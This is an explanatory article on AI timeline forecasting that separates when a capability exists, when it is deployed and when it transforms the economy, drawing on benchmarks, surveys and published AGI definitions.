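# AI milestones: when a capability exists, when it is deployed and when it changes the economy

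## Three different dates: capability, deployment and impact

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some milestone. The milestone people ask about most is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most or all cognitive work. Published dates for it range from the next few years to the middle of the century and beyond, partly because forecasters are dating different events. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American policy research organisation RAND, give the example of a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major labour impact until 2045. Both may be right, because the researcher is dating the first system able to do the work, while the economist is dating the year when AI has taken over enough work to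 show in the employment figures.

The two predictions can both be right only if a long delay is possible, though, because together they describe a world that has had AGI for up to fifteen years without a major change in who does what work. Someone who expects AGI to do most office work within three years of its invention has to reject one of the dates, however carefully everyone defines their terms.

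Deployment lag is the time between the arrival of a capability and its use at some stated level. The level matters because the same product might reach its first paying customer in a few weeks but might take decades to be used by half of all firms.

A second term, transformative AI, often turns up in the same conversations as AGI and means something else. AGI is a description of what a system can do. Sarma and colleagues use it for systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Transformative AI is a description of what happens to the world. They trace the term to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 defined it as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution; forecasters often turn this into a number, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. An AGI that never leaves its developer's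 data centre would satisfy the first definition and might have no effect that satisfies the second. A large collection of narrower systems could in principle do the reverse. (Survey questions have definitions of their own, some of which mix the two.)

### RAND's three stages

Sarma and colleagues divide AI's progress from the laboratory to the economy into three stages. Their framework is the clearest statement of this distinction available, but they present their text as a synthesis of existing work, and it contains no new data. Language models drafted most of it, and the human authors then checked and revised it.

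*Capability existence* is when an AI system first has a given capability, probably inside the company that built it. The natural evidence is a test with a stated task, a success rate and a cost. Sarma and colleagues doubt that tests can always show whether a capability exists, because a benchmark (a fixed set of problems with scored answers) can establish performance on a narrow task, but the broad abilities that worry people most may be hard to verify in a laboratory.

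*Operational deployment* occurs when widely used products or workflows incorporate the capability, but before it has broad effects on society. The evidence for it is how many firms use the capability, for how many hours and for which tasks.

*Onset of societal transformation* is the point at which AI begins to have measurable effects, at significant scale, on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics. Governments already publish statistics on productivity and labour markets, but there is no equivalent series for national security or geopolitics, and people will presumably argue long afterwards about when AI began to affect them.

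### Invention, innovation, adoption, diffusion

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use four terms that build on the theory of how innovations spread. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation is the development of products that people and businesses can use. Adoption is the decision by a person, team or firm to use a technology. Diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption rises, and for a sufficiently disruptive technology it may require changes to firms, norms and laws.

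In an example from a reviewer for the online law journal Jotwell, building the next version of a language model is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan matches each step to a type of evidence. Benchmarks measure methods. Uplift studies, which test how much professionals gain from a tool in realistic work, measure products. Surveys measure early adoption, and economic indicators measure how organisations and institutions later adapt. These terms correspond roughly to RAND's stages as follows.

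| RAND's stage | Nearest terms in Narayanan and Kapoor | Narayanan's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability existence | Invention, and some of innovation | Benchmarks, uplift studies |
| Operational deployment | The rest of innovation, adoption, early diffusion | Surveys |
| Onset of societal transformation | Late diffusion | Economic indicators |

The stages match only loosely in several places, including the boundary between a capable model and a capable product. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this reveals very little about its ability to practise law, because the exam rewards recall of subject matter and much of a lawyer's work is different. The ability to pass the bar exam existed in 2023, but if the capability is defined as doing a junior lawyer's job, somebody may have to build the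 application, connect it to the firm's files and try it on real cases before anyone can tell whether it exists. In that case, RAND's first stage ends partway through the innovation stage.

The word "deployment" is more ambiguous. RAND's phrase covers both widely used products and workflows, which can be years apart. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "deployment is not diffusion", because a developer can give hundreds of millions of people access to a new capability almost at once without most of them using it. Their example is the "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which work through a problem at length before answering. Almost a year after their release, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

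RAND's stages begin at dates, at least in principle, whereas innovation and diffusion are processes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these processes reinforce each other: people use a product, its makers learn from the use, and the product improves. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop largely because each improvement depended on driving in more realistic conditions, and safety limited how fast developers could extend the driving. In such cases, full capability is partly a result of deployment.

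### In the lab or in the field

In the 2023 essay *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab Or In The Field?*, Steve Newman notes that nuclear weapons have a start date, the Trinity test at 5:29 a.m. on 16 July 1945. He expects no comparable date for AGI and compares its arrival to the rise of e-commerce.

One paper puts the chance of "transformative AGI" by 2043 below 1%. It models when human-level robots, bodies included, would be available in mass quantities for less than $25 an hour. The estimate therefore need not imply extreme scepticism about the technology. A reader could find it sensible and still expect a disembodied human-level AI in some data centre by 2030.

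Newman lists ten properties on which an AGI in the lab can differ from one in the field:

- cost, the number of copies that the available chips can run, and speed
- quality of work, and the amount of human help it needs
- whether it has learnt the particular job, and whether it copes with the mess of a real workplace
- reliability and safety
- whether it has a body
- whether anyone is in fact using it

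He argues that a human-level AI would be a laboratory curiosity at $1,000 an hour but "profoundly transformative" at $1 an hour. He assumed that the computation available per dollar was growing by about 27% a year and that the efficiency of AI algorithms was doubling every nine months. Over two years, computation per dollar would grow by a factor of about 1.6 and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of about 6.3, so the cost would fall roughly tenfold. Going from $1,000 to $1 takes three tenfold falls, or six years.

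Those are 2023 figures, and Newman warns that the trends might not hold and that the first AGI might not start at $1,000. He also acknowledges in a footnote that a *superhuman* AGI at that price could be much more than a curiosity. Still, in his calculation price alone causes a lag of several years, before counting any delays from regulators or reluctant managers. He recommends that forecasters publish a map of the rollout instead of a single date.

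### A bookkeeping AI, from demonstration to statistics

Suppose a developer wants to build an AI that can do a company's bookkeeping. (The example and all its dates are invented.) Somebody first has to define the task. For a firm of fifty people, the definition might be that the system must record every invoice and payment, reconcile the bank statements and close the accounts each month, with no more errors than a competent bookkeeper and at a lower cost.

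In year 0 the developer runs a new model on the live books of twenty firms for three months. Outside accountants check the results, and the system meets the standard. This trial ends the first stage. The capability now exists, but hardly anyone outside the company knows about it.

The books were live, which matters because old ledgers contain corrections that an accountant made later, so a test on them might include the answers. The medical software company Epic had a similar problem with a tool for predicting sepsis. As Narayanan and Kapoor recount, one of the model's inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics. The tool looked accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals.

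In year 1 the developer sells its AI bookkeeper as part of a popular accounting package. By year 2 a million firms have access to it. Most use it to read receipts, and a person still closes the monthly accounts, because the system lacks information such as which supplier always bills twice, and the owner does not know who is liable if the tax return is wrong. Firms resolve these problems slowly, each on its own. In year 5 a survey finds that a quarter of small firms let the AI close their accounts with only a spot check. If forecasters had agreed beforehand on a quarter as the threshold, that level of use ends the second stage. If they had agreed on a tenth, the stage might have ended in year 3.

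Employment changes even later. Some bookkeepers retire and their firms do not replace them, while others switch to chasing unpaid bills. The first measurable impact comes in year 9, when the national statistics office publishes figures showing the number of bookkeepers well below its earlier trend, and economists can attribute the difference to AI by comparing early and late adopters.

If bookkeeping takes up 1% of the country's labour and the AI saves half of it, the total saving is 0.5% of labour. Spread over the eight years since the product went on sale, that adds about 0.06 percentage points a year to national productivity growth, too little to distinguish from the ordinary noise in the data. No bookkeeping AI would bring about RAND's third stage on its own, so a forecast of that stage is a forecast about many capabilities, each with its own lag.

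The example follows one system through the stages, but in practice several generations are at different stages at the same time. By year 5, firms are adopting a five-year-old model, while its developer may be testing a successor that can do the finance director's job. The speed of adoption also differs by sector. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), coding assistants were widely adopted by software developers within one to four years of release, whereas diagnostic systems that match human accuracy in research settings often need another three to five years for approval, integration and training. So weaker systems could well have a large economic effect before the first AGI.

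### Effects that come early

Some economic effects come before the capability exists. Sarma and colleagues report that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta were investing more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure because of what they expected AI to be able to do. That spending affects construction and electricity demand now. Expectations can also affect the labour market. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, but Narayanan cites projections that the profession will grow for decades. If medical students had followed Hinton's advice, hospitals would have had fewer radiologists to hire, even though no AI could do the job.

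Sufficiently capable systems might also change the usual sequence by helping with their own rollout. Sarma and colleagues caution against assuming that historical gaps will hold, such as the two to four decades between the first electrification of American factories and sector-wide productivity gains. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, goes much further. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, its members say they expect AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years and to emerge capable enough to make most arguments about what AI cannot do irrelevant. The two camps later wrote a joint article for Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), in which one side still expects a radically transformed world within a decade and the other expects gradual, year-on-year improvement. Both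 sides are clear about which stage they are discussing, but they disagree about capability and about whether enough of it would shorten the lag.

AI can also cause harm before it becomes a product. Sarma and colleagues observe that a model able to help design dangerous pathogens is a concern from the moment it exists, whether or not anyone can buy it. Newman thinks a few expert-level systems in a single lab might be enough for an engineered pandemic, provided their expertise also covered the practical side of synthesis and distribution. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, hold that risks, like benefits, arise mainly when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. Part of this disagreement is about how to classify *internal deployment*, in which a developer uses its own system before releasing it to others or without ever doing so. A company that uses an unreleased model for its own research can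 have an accident with it, even though no customer survey would show that the model was in use.

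## When a capability can be said to exist

RAND's first stage begins when some system first has a capability, even if nobody outside the developer knows about it. But people who say that an AI "can" do something may mean any of four things, each with its own test.

| Meaning | Test |
|---|---|
| Done once | Someone has checked at least one success, on a task whose answer the system could not have copied. The cost and the number of failed attempts do not matter. |
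| Done reliably | On a stated set of tasks, with a fixed set-up and one attempt at each, the success rate reaches a stated figure. |
| Done for less than a wage | One acceptable result costs less than a person would charge for it, after counting failed attempts and the time people spend checking. |
| Done outside the developer's premises | A customer with no special arrangement can get the system and obtain the same result on their own work. |

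Systems usually meet these tests in order, but not always. For example, a free chatbot is available to everyone, even for tasks it does badly. *Capability arrival* is the first time some system does a stated kind of work at a stated reliability and cost. This definition requires figures for the second and third tests but does not depend on the fourth.

### One success

One success is often enough in mathematics, because a theorem has to be proved only once. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes a test of this kind. The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who catalogues the problems posed by Paul Erdős, picked 68 that he thought significant and difficult, all unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt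 at each problem, which ends when it has spent $300 or worked for 72 hours.

OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems under these rules, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI then ran Astra again, less systematically, with larger budgets and varied set-ups, and it solved three more. It solved two of those, problems 548 and 571, in only one of three attempts each, which doesn't count as reliable by any ordinary threshold.

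The low rate may not matter much here. Lean rejects bad proofs automatically, so a model that needs a few attempts ends up proving the same theorem as one that never fails. By contrast, a bookkeeping system that closed the accounts correctly in one month out of three would be useless, because the owner would have to redo all three months to find out which was right.

Failure on this test is harder to interpret. When an OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem, its written argument was 18 pages long, but the later Lean version had 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the argument relied on. Astra might have outlined some of the missing proofs but spent its whole budget before it finished writing them in Lean.

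Successes can also mislead if nobody reports the failures. Epoch AI notes that the most impressive mathematical results have come from inside AI companies, which disclosed little about how they got them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of its 68 problems had been solved by 29 October 2026, with many of the solutions coming from a batch of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. A proof shows that a problem has been solved once, but to judge the system's reliability, a reader would also need to know what else it had tried.

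### The 50% and 80% time horizons

METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures reliability against the length of a task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people do a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks against the clock. A model then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve that predicts its chance of success from the time people needed. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it passes through 80%. (Neither is the time the model itself takes, which is usually much shorter.)

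The curve has only two adjustable numbers, as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) sets out. For a task that takes people a time t, the formula amounts to:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is far below h when β is small.

The 50% and 80% horizons were far apart for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. On METR's original set of tasks, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as older models', according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The ratio between the two horizons, almost 11, implies a β of about 0.58. With that value, the curve gives Opus 4.5 a 71% chance of completing a one-hour task and a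 43% chance of completing an eight-hour one, so there is no task length at which it stops being able to do the work.

METR (2026) points out that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to spot. Extending the same curve to 98% gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 22 seconds, but that figure is not reliable. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be measured as zero. So there is currently no good way to measure whether the capability exists for work that demands the highest reliability.

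The gap for Opus 4.5 is uncertain. METR's 95% interval for the 50% figure runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The shape of the curve also exaggerates the gap, because a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve. METR showed this with a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, by altering the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made the model's results strictly better, but its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. In March 2026, METR also found a mistake that had made all its curves too shallow. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how it re-estimated many models on a larger set of tasks.

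For recent models, METR found that reasonable alternative curves lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Applying both extremes to Opus 4.5 would give a 50% horizon of roughly 3 hours and an 80% horizon of roughly 54 minutes, so the choice of threshold would still change the horizon by a factor of three or four.

A model with a 50% success rate overall may still be reliable on some tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. A firm that learnt which tasks were in the first group could rely on the model for those. These results are for software and research tasks, and METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves looking at a screen and operating a computer.

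### The software around the model

A model's success rate also depends on its *harness*, the software that passes it information, carries out its actions and controls what it remembers. The harness can make a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation. The player must work out each game's rules and goal, and the score compares the number of actions it takes with the number people needed.

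ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes that it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own memory features, which preserve the model's private reasoning from one step to the next and compress a long history instead of dropping it.

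OpenAI had already complained about this in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which concerns an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness threw away the model's reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest moves from the record once it passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. With both problems fixed, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

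ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and that harness is clearly the fairer way to compare companies. For the narrower question of whether any system can do the task, the higher score seems the right one. The adapter gives Astra a better memory but no knowledge of the games, and OpenAI uses the same kind of memory in its products. It would be different if the engineers had built a maze-solver into the harness. (In another experiment Astra wrote its own maze-solver, and ARC Prize treats that result as the joint performance of the model and its tools.)

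### What a result costs

Astra's 99.9% is an example of a system being reliable but more expensive than people. The run cost $18,817. ARC Prize had paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for each game they completed, or about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. At that rate, the same money would have bought almost 1,500 human attempts, and the benchmark's public set has only 25 games. The testers were ordinary members of the public, and many played less efficiently than Astra, but an employer could have hired many of them for the cost of the run.

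The Erdős problems show why the price of a solution should include failed attempts. Astra disproved problem 74 in all six attempts, at a cost of $47 to $271 each, which is low for a result that Bloom would expect a high-level journal to publish. But nobody knew beforehand that problem 74 was one of the easy ones. The fixed-budget run cost roughly $20,000 for two solutions, or $10,000 each. Across all attempts, Epoch AI spent over $220,000 for five solutions, or at least $44,000 each.

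The comparison with a wage is loose, because there is no going rate for solving a problem that no person has solved. But $271 would buy very little of a mathematician's time, and somebody who wanted only problem 74 solved could reasonably say that Astra did it reliably and for less than a wage. They could not have bought the result themselves, because Epoch AI was using a version that OpenAI had not yet released. On that view, Astra passes the first three tests but fails the fourth.

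### Tests built from paid work

Puzzle games and open conjectures are very different from most jobs. Two benchmarks from 2025 were designed to be more representative, comparing AI with professionals on the kind of work people are paid to do.

OpenAI's GDPval benchmark covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, registered nurses and mechanical engineers. OpenAI developed its 1,320 tasks with professionals who had an average of 14 years' experience, according to Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. Each task asks for a finished product such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. The original score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work beats or ties with a human expert's. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. At the benchmark's launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, ahead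 of OpenAI's GPT-5, according to TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks*. The early results suggested that AI was approaching the quality of expert work.

Newer results use a different scale. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard* gives models a web browser and a command line and rates them by blind comparisons with one another, using the Elo system from chess. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the usual Elo formula, Astra would win about 44% of comparisons between the two. Astra took only 24 turns per task, against 45 for Sol, so it may have stopped working too soon. These ratings rank the models but do not show whether any of them matches a professional.

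The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, tests AI agents on complete freelance projects. It contains 240 projects from 358 verified freelancers, worth a combined $144,000, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's version is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5%, or six projects, in October 2025. About eight months later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, though The Decoder gives 16.1%. The newer models also had better software around them, so the gain is not due to the models alone.

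AI could approach expert quality on GDPval and fail 97.5% of the freelance projects in the same year partly because the projects can be larger. A GDPval task is a single piece of work with clear instructions, whereas a freelance project may contain many pieces, and the client can reject all of it because of one. If a project has ten parts and the AI does each acceptably 85% of the time, independently, it will get all ten right only about 20% of the time. The kinds of work also differ, and success on one kind is a poor guide to success on another. Neither benchmark covers a whole job, and OpenAI acknowledges that GDPval does not yet capture interactive work, in which a client answers questions and changes their mind.

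The average project in the Remote Labor Index is worth $600. If 15.8% of attempts succeed and a failed one is worth nothing, an attempt is worth about $95 to the client on average. It is worthwhile only if writing the brief, running the model and checking the result cost less than that in total. This assumes that the AI does as well on expensive projects as on cheap ones, which seems optimistic.

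### Systems that outsiders cannot use

A company can have a capable system and decide not to sell it widely. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to partners in a programme called Project Glasswing, according to a company blog, Digital Applied (2026). METR measured an early version, which provided independent evidence of what the system could do, and added it to its public chart in May 2026. METR warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

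OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced access first for a limited set of organisations, then within days for paying ChatGPT users and outside developers. Which customer is counted therefore changes the date very little for Astra, but it could change the date by months or years for a model that stays with selected partners.

A model can also become unavailable after release without its capabilities ceasing to exist. Digital Applied reports that Claude Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June 2026 and became unavailable three days later because of US export-control requirements, with a return expected around 1 July.

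It makes sense to count a withheld system as having a capability if somebody credible has tested it, but it can be hard for outsiders to find out that the capability exists. METR publishes a model's time horizon only after the model is public, and it warns against treating its chart as a complete record of the most capable models. Sarma and colleagues expect that legal, regulatory or strategic constraints could keep an AGI-level system inside its developer for some time. The first public evidence of a capability therefore shows the latest date it could have arrived, and it may have arrived earlier.

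Newman's essay *When We Forecast AGI, Do We Mean In The Lab* asks whether we would "have AGI" if a laboratory could barely run one human-level intelligence that filled an entire data centre. If that system did any desk job as dependably as a good employee, it would pass the first two tests. It would fail the fourth, and it would also fail the third unless the data centre cost less to run than one employee. It would be odd to deny that AGI existed, even though the economy would have gained only the equivalent of one worker.

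The laboratory might assign its new worker to AI research, but one more researcher of ordinary ability would hardly speed up a company that already employs many. Newman asks whether AI would need thousands or millions of virtual workers to accelerate its own development significantly, and he thinks massive changes to the economy would take many millions of workers, probably with physical bodies. At the rate he assumed in 2023, efficiency would improve a thousandfold in six years, which would let the same data centre run a thousand copies of the worker.

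### Whether AGI has already arrived

Astra's launch started an argument about whether AGI was already here. According to noze's commentary *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that ARC-AGI-3 "is now saturated", and press reports turned this into an announcement that the era of broadly human-level AI had begun. OpenAI's announcement also cited scores of 100% on ExploitBench and 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems. These are claims that Astra does certain things reliably, but they do not establish AGI because the tests do not cover most cognitive work.

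Some of the coverage also exaggerated the improvement. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own launch story compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still an eightfold increase.

ARC Prize celebrated the result but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra met the efficiency part on these games, using fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", which leaves open the possibility that Astra is AGI but nobody has shown it. His objection is about the range of skills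 the model has been tested on. ARC Prize measures efficiency in actions, so the model's price doesn't affect whether it meets the definition.

Others have needed less evidence. In 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen thought, from his impression of using it, that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, was AGI. Such an impression relies on the "done once" standard, because a few remarkable answers can create it however often the model fails.

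Someone who reserves the term for an AI worker that clients could hire for most remote projects is relying on the "done for less than a wage" criterion. The latest Remote Labor Index results are strong evidence that Fable 5 is not such a worker, since it failed about five projects in six, but they do not include Astra.

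## How published AGI definitions mix the stages

The argument over Astra was partly about which definition of AGI to use. Some definitions describe only what a system can do, while others also require that customers can buy it, that it earns a certain amount of money or that it changes the world to a certain extent. A forecast based on the second kind includes some or all of the deployment lag.

The table below gives the operative words of the best-known definitions. HLMI (high-level machine intelligence) and FAOL (full automation of labour) are the two main milestones in a series of surveys by the research group AI Impacts. Their wording here comes from the survey of AI researchers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Metaculus is a website where members of the public forecast the answers to questions with written criteria. LEAP, the Longitudinal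 Expert AI Panel, regularly surveys scientists, industry leaders, economists and people with good forecasting records. Its AGI question comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

| Definition | Operative words | What a forecast of it dates |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Capability |
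| HLMI | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | Capability, at less than a wage |
| FAOL | "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply", whatever the occupation | Capability, possibly before anyone has built the machines |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | A system "devised, tested, and publicly announced" that passes four tests, including a school mathematics exam and an Atari game | Capability, once it is public |
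| Metaculus, "general AI" | The same, with harder tests that include assembling a model car | Capability, including robotics, once it is public |
| LEAP | A "commercially available" system that outperforms leading professionals in non-physical work | The start of deployment, plus expert agreement |
| Karnofsky's transformative AI | AI that "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution" | Impact |
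| Microsoft–OpenAI agreement, as the press reported it in 2024 | Systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits | Adoption, through sales |

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by performance on "economically valuable" work, and Sarma and colleagues chose a similar definition because it emphasises measurable performance on tasks. Such a definition depends on the economy as well as on capability, because which work is valuable changes as the economy does. When AI makes a task cheap, the task loses much of its market value and people move to work that AI cannot yet do. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point when they describe humans as a moving target. If the test is always the most valuable work of the day, adoption of each system makes the test harder for the next one, so the definition needs a base year for deciding which work counts.

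Metaculus's criteria avoid this problem because the tests are fixed, but a system might pass them all and still be unable to do most jobs. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts based on such thresholds have moved from about 50 years away to about five years from 2025, even where the criteria include robotics.

"Transformative AI by 2040" could mean either that by 2040 somebody has built the system that will eventually cause the transition, or that the transition is under way by then.

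The profit figure is the worst guide to capability. A company could earn $100 billion by selling advertising in a chatbot that nobody considers AGI, or it could build a human-level system and lose most of the profit to competitors with similar ones. In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI announced a revised agreement that replaced this figure with a requirement that an independent expert panel verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI.

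### Commercial availability and a majority vote

LEAP's question is the most detailed of these, and it also mixes the most stages. The system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Running it may cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour. It must be on sale. Finally, the panellists are forecasting when more than half of them will agree that such a system exists. (A footnote to the same results sets a different standard: top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.)

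The cost limit makes LEAP's AGI easier to reach than HLMI in one respect, since HLMI has to be cheaper than a person. An employer who paid five times the wage would need some other reason to use the system, such as speed. The difference may not matter for long. If costs fell tenfold every two years, as Newman assumed in 2023, the price would drop from five times a wage to the same as a wage in about 17 months.

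Requiring the system to be on sale could add more time. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies and universities for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Of these, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. If they are right, a system could meet LEAP's performance standard years before LEAP's date.

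The majority vote adds a further delay, because experts have to become convinced. Suppose one panellist expects the technology in 2035, followed by five years of secrecy and ten years of argument about whether it qualifies. Another expects it in 2049 and agreement a year later. Both would answer 2050, though they disagree by 14 years about when the capability will arrive.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* had a similar problem with another question. It originally presented predictions about what panellists would say as ordinary probabilities. After readers objected, the institute corrected the text, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say in 2030 that AI most closely matches a "rapid" progress scenario.

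In the April and May 2026 round, the median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, their median forecast for the year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually accurate prediction records, gave 2047.

It would be a mistake to read 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. With a 20% chance of no agreement this century, the overall probability reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%. Drawing a straight line between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065 puts that at about 2057. (This is rough, because it combines medians from separate questions.)

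### Two almost identical milestones, 69 years apart

The AI Impacts survey shows how much a forecast date can depend on wording, even when the definition covers only capability. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. They asked some about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others about full automation of labor (FAOL). They told both groups to ignore any work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

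Grace and colleagues counted each of 39 narrower tasks as "feasible" if one of the best-resourced laboratories "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to". Respondents had to ignore whether any laboratory would choose to. A task can be feasible in this sense slightly before it reaches RAND's first stage, because nobody has to have built the system yet. FAOL's "could be built" is similar.

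By their definitions, FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can presumably do every occupation, and FAOL doesn't require the machines to exist. Yet the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 (1,714 respondents) and a 50% chance of FAOL only by 2116 (774 respondents). The 10% dates were much closer, at 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL.

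A newer round of the survey had a similar result. Katja Grace writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she has run the survey four times, most recently in 2024. AI Impacts collected the 2024 answers in December and published them in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) from the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
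|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The 2024 round had a response rate of 10%, and AI Impacts analysed responses from 1,580 people. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts sampled from. This weakens a survey about capability, because these researchers are the most likely to have seen unreleased systems.

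### Possible explanations for the gap

Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. They suggest several explanations, which other survey results help narrow down.

One possible explanation is that the two questions describe the same event and people respond differently to "tasks" and "occupations". Question format has large effects in this survey. Respondents asked for the year in which HLMI would reach a given probability implied a 50% date 17 years away, while those asked for the probability in a given year implied 34 years. The difference between HLMI and FAOL is larger, with HLMI 24 years away and FAOL 93.

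The method of combining answers may push the later date further into the future. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the analyst has to fit a curve to each person's few answers and then merge the curves, and that both steps involve judgement. The fixed years were usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. If FAOL used the same intervals, half its respondents gave no probability for any year near 2116, so the date depends heavily on the shape of the curves.

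The questions also came in a different order. Before estimating a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for automating every job.

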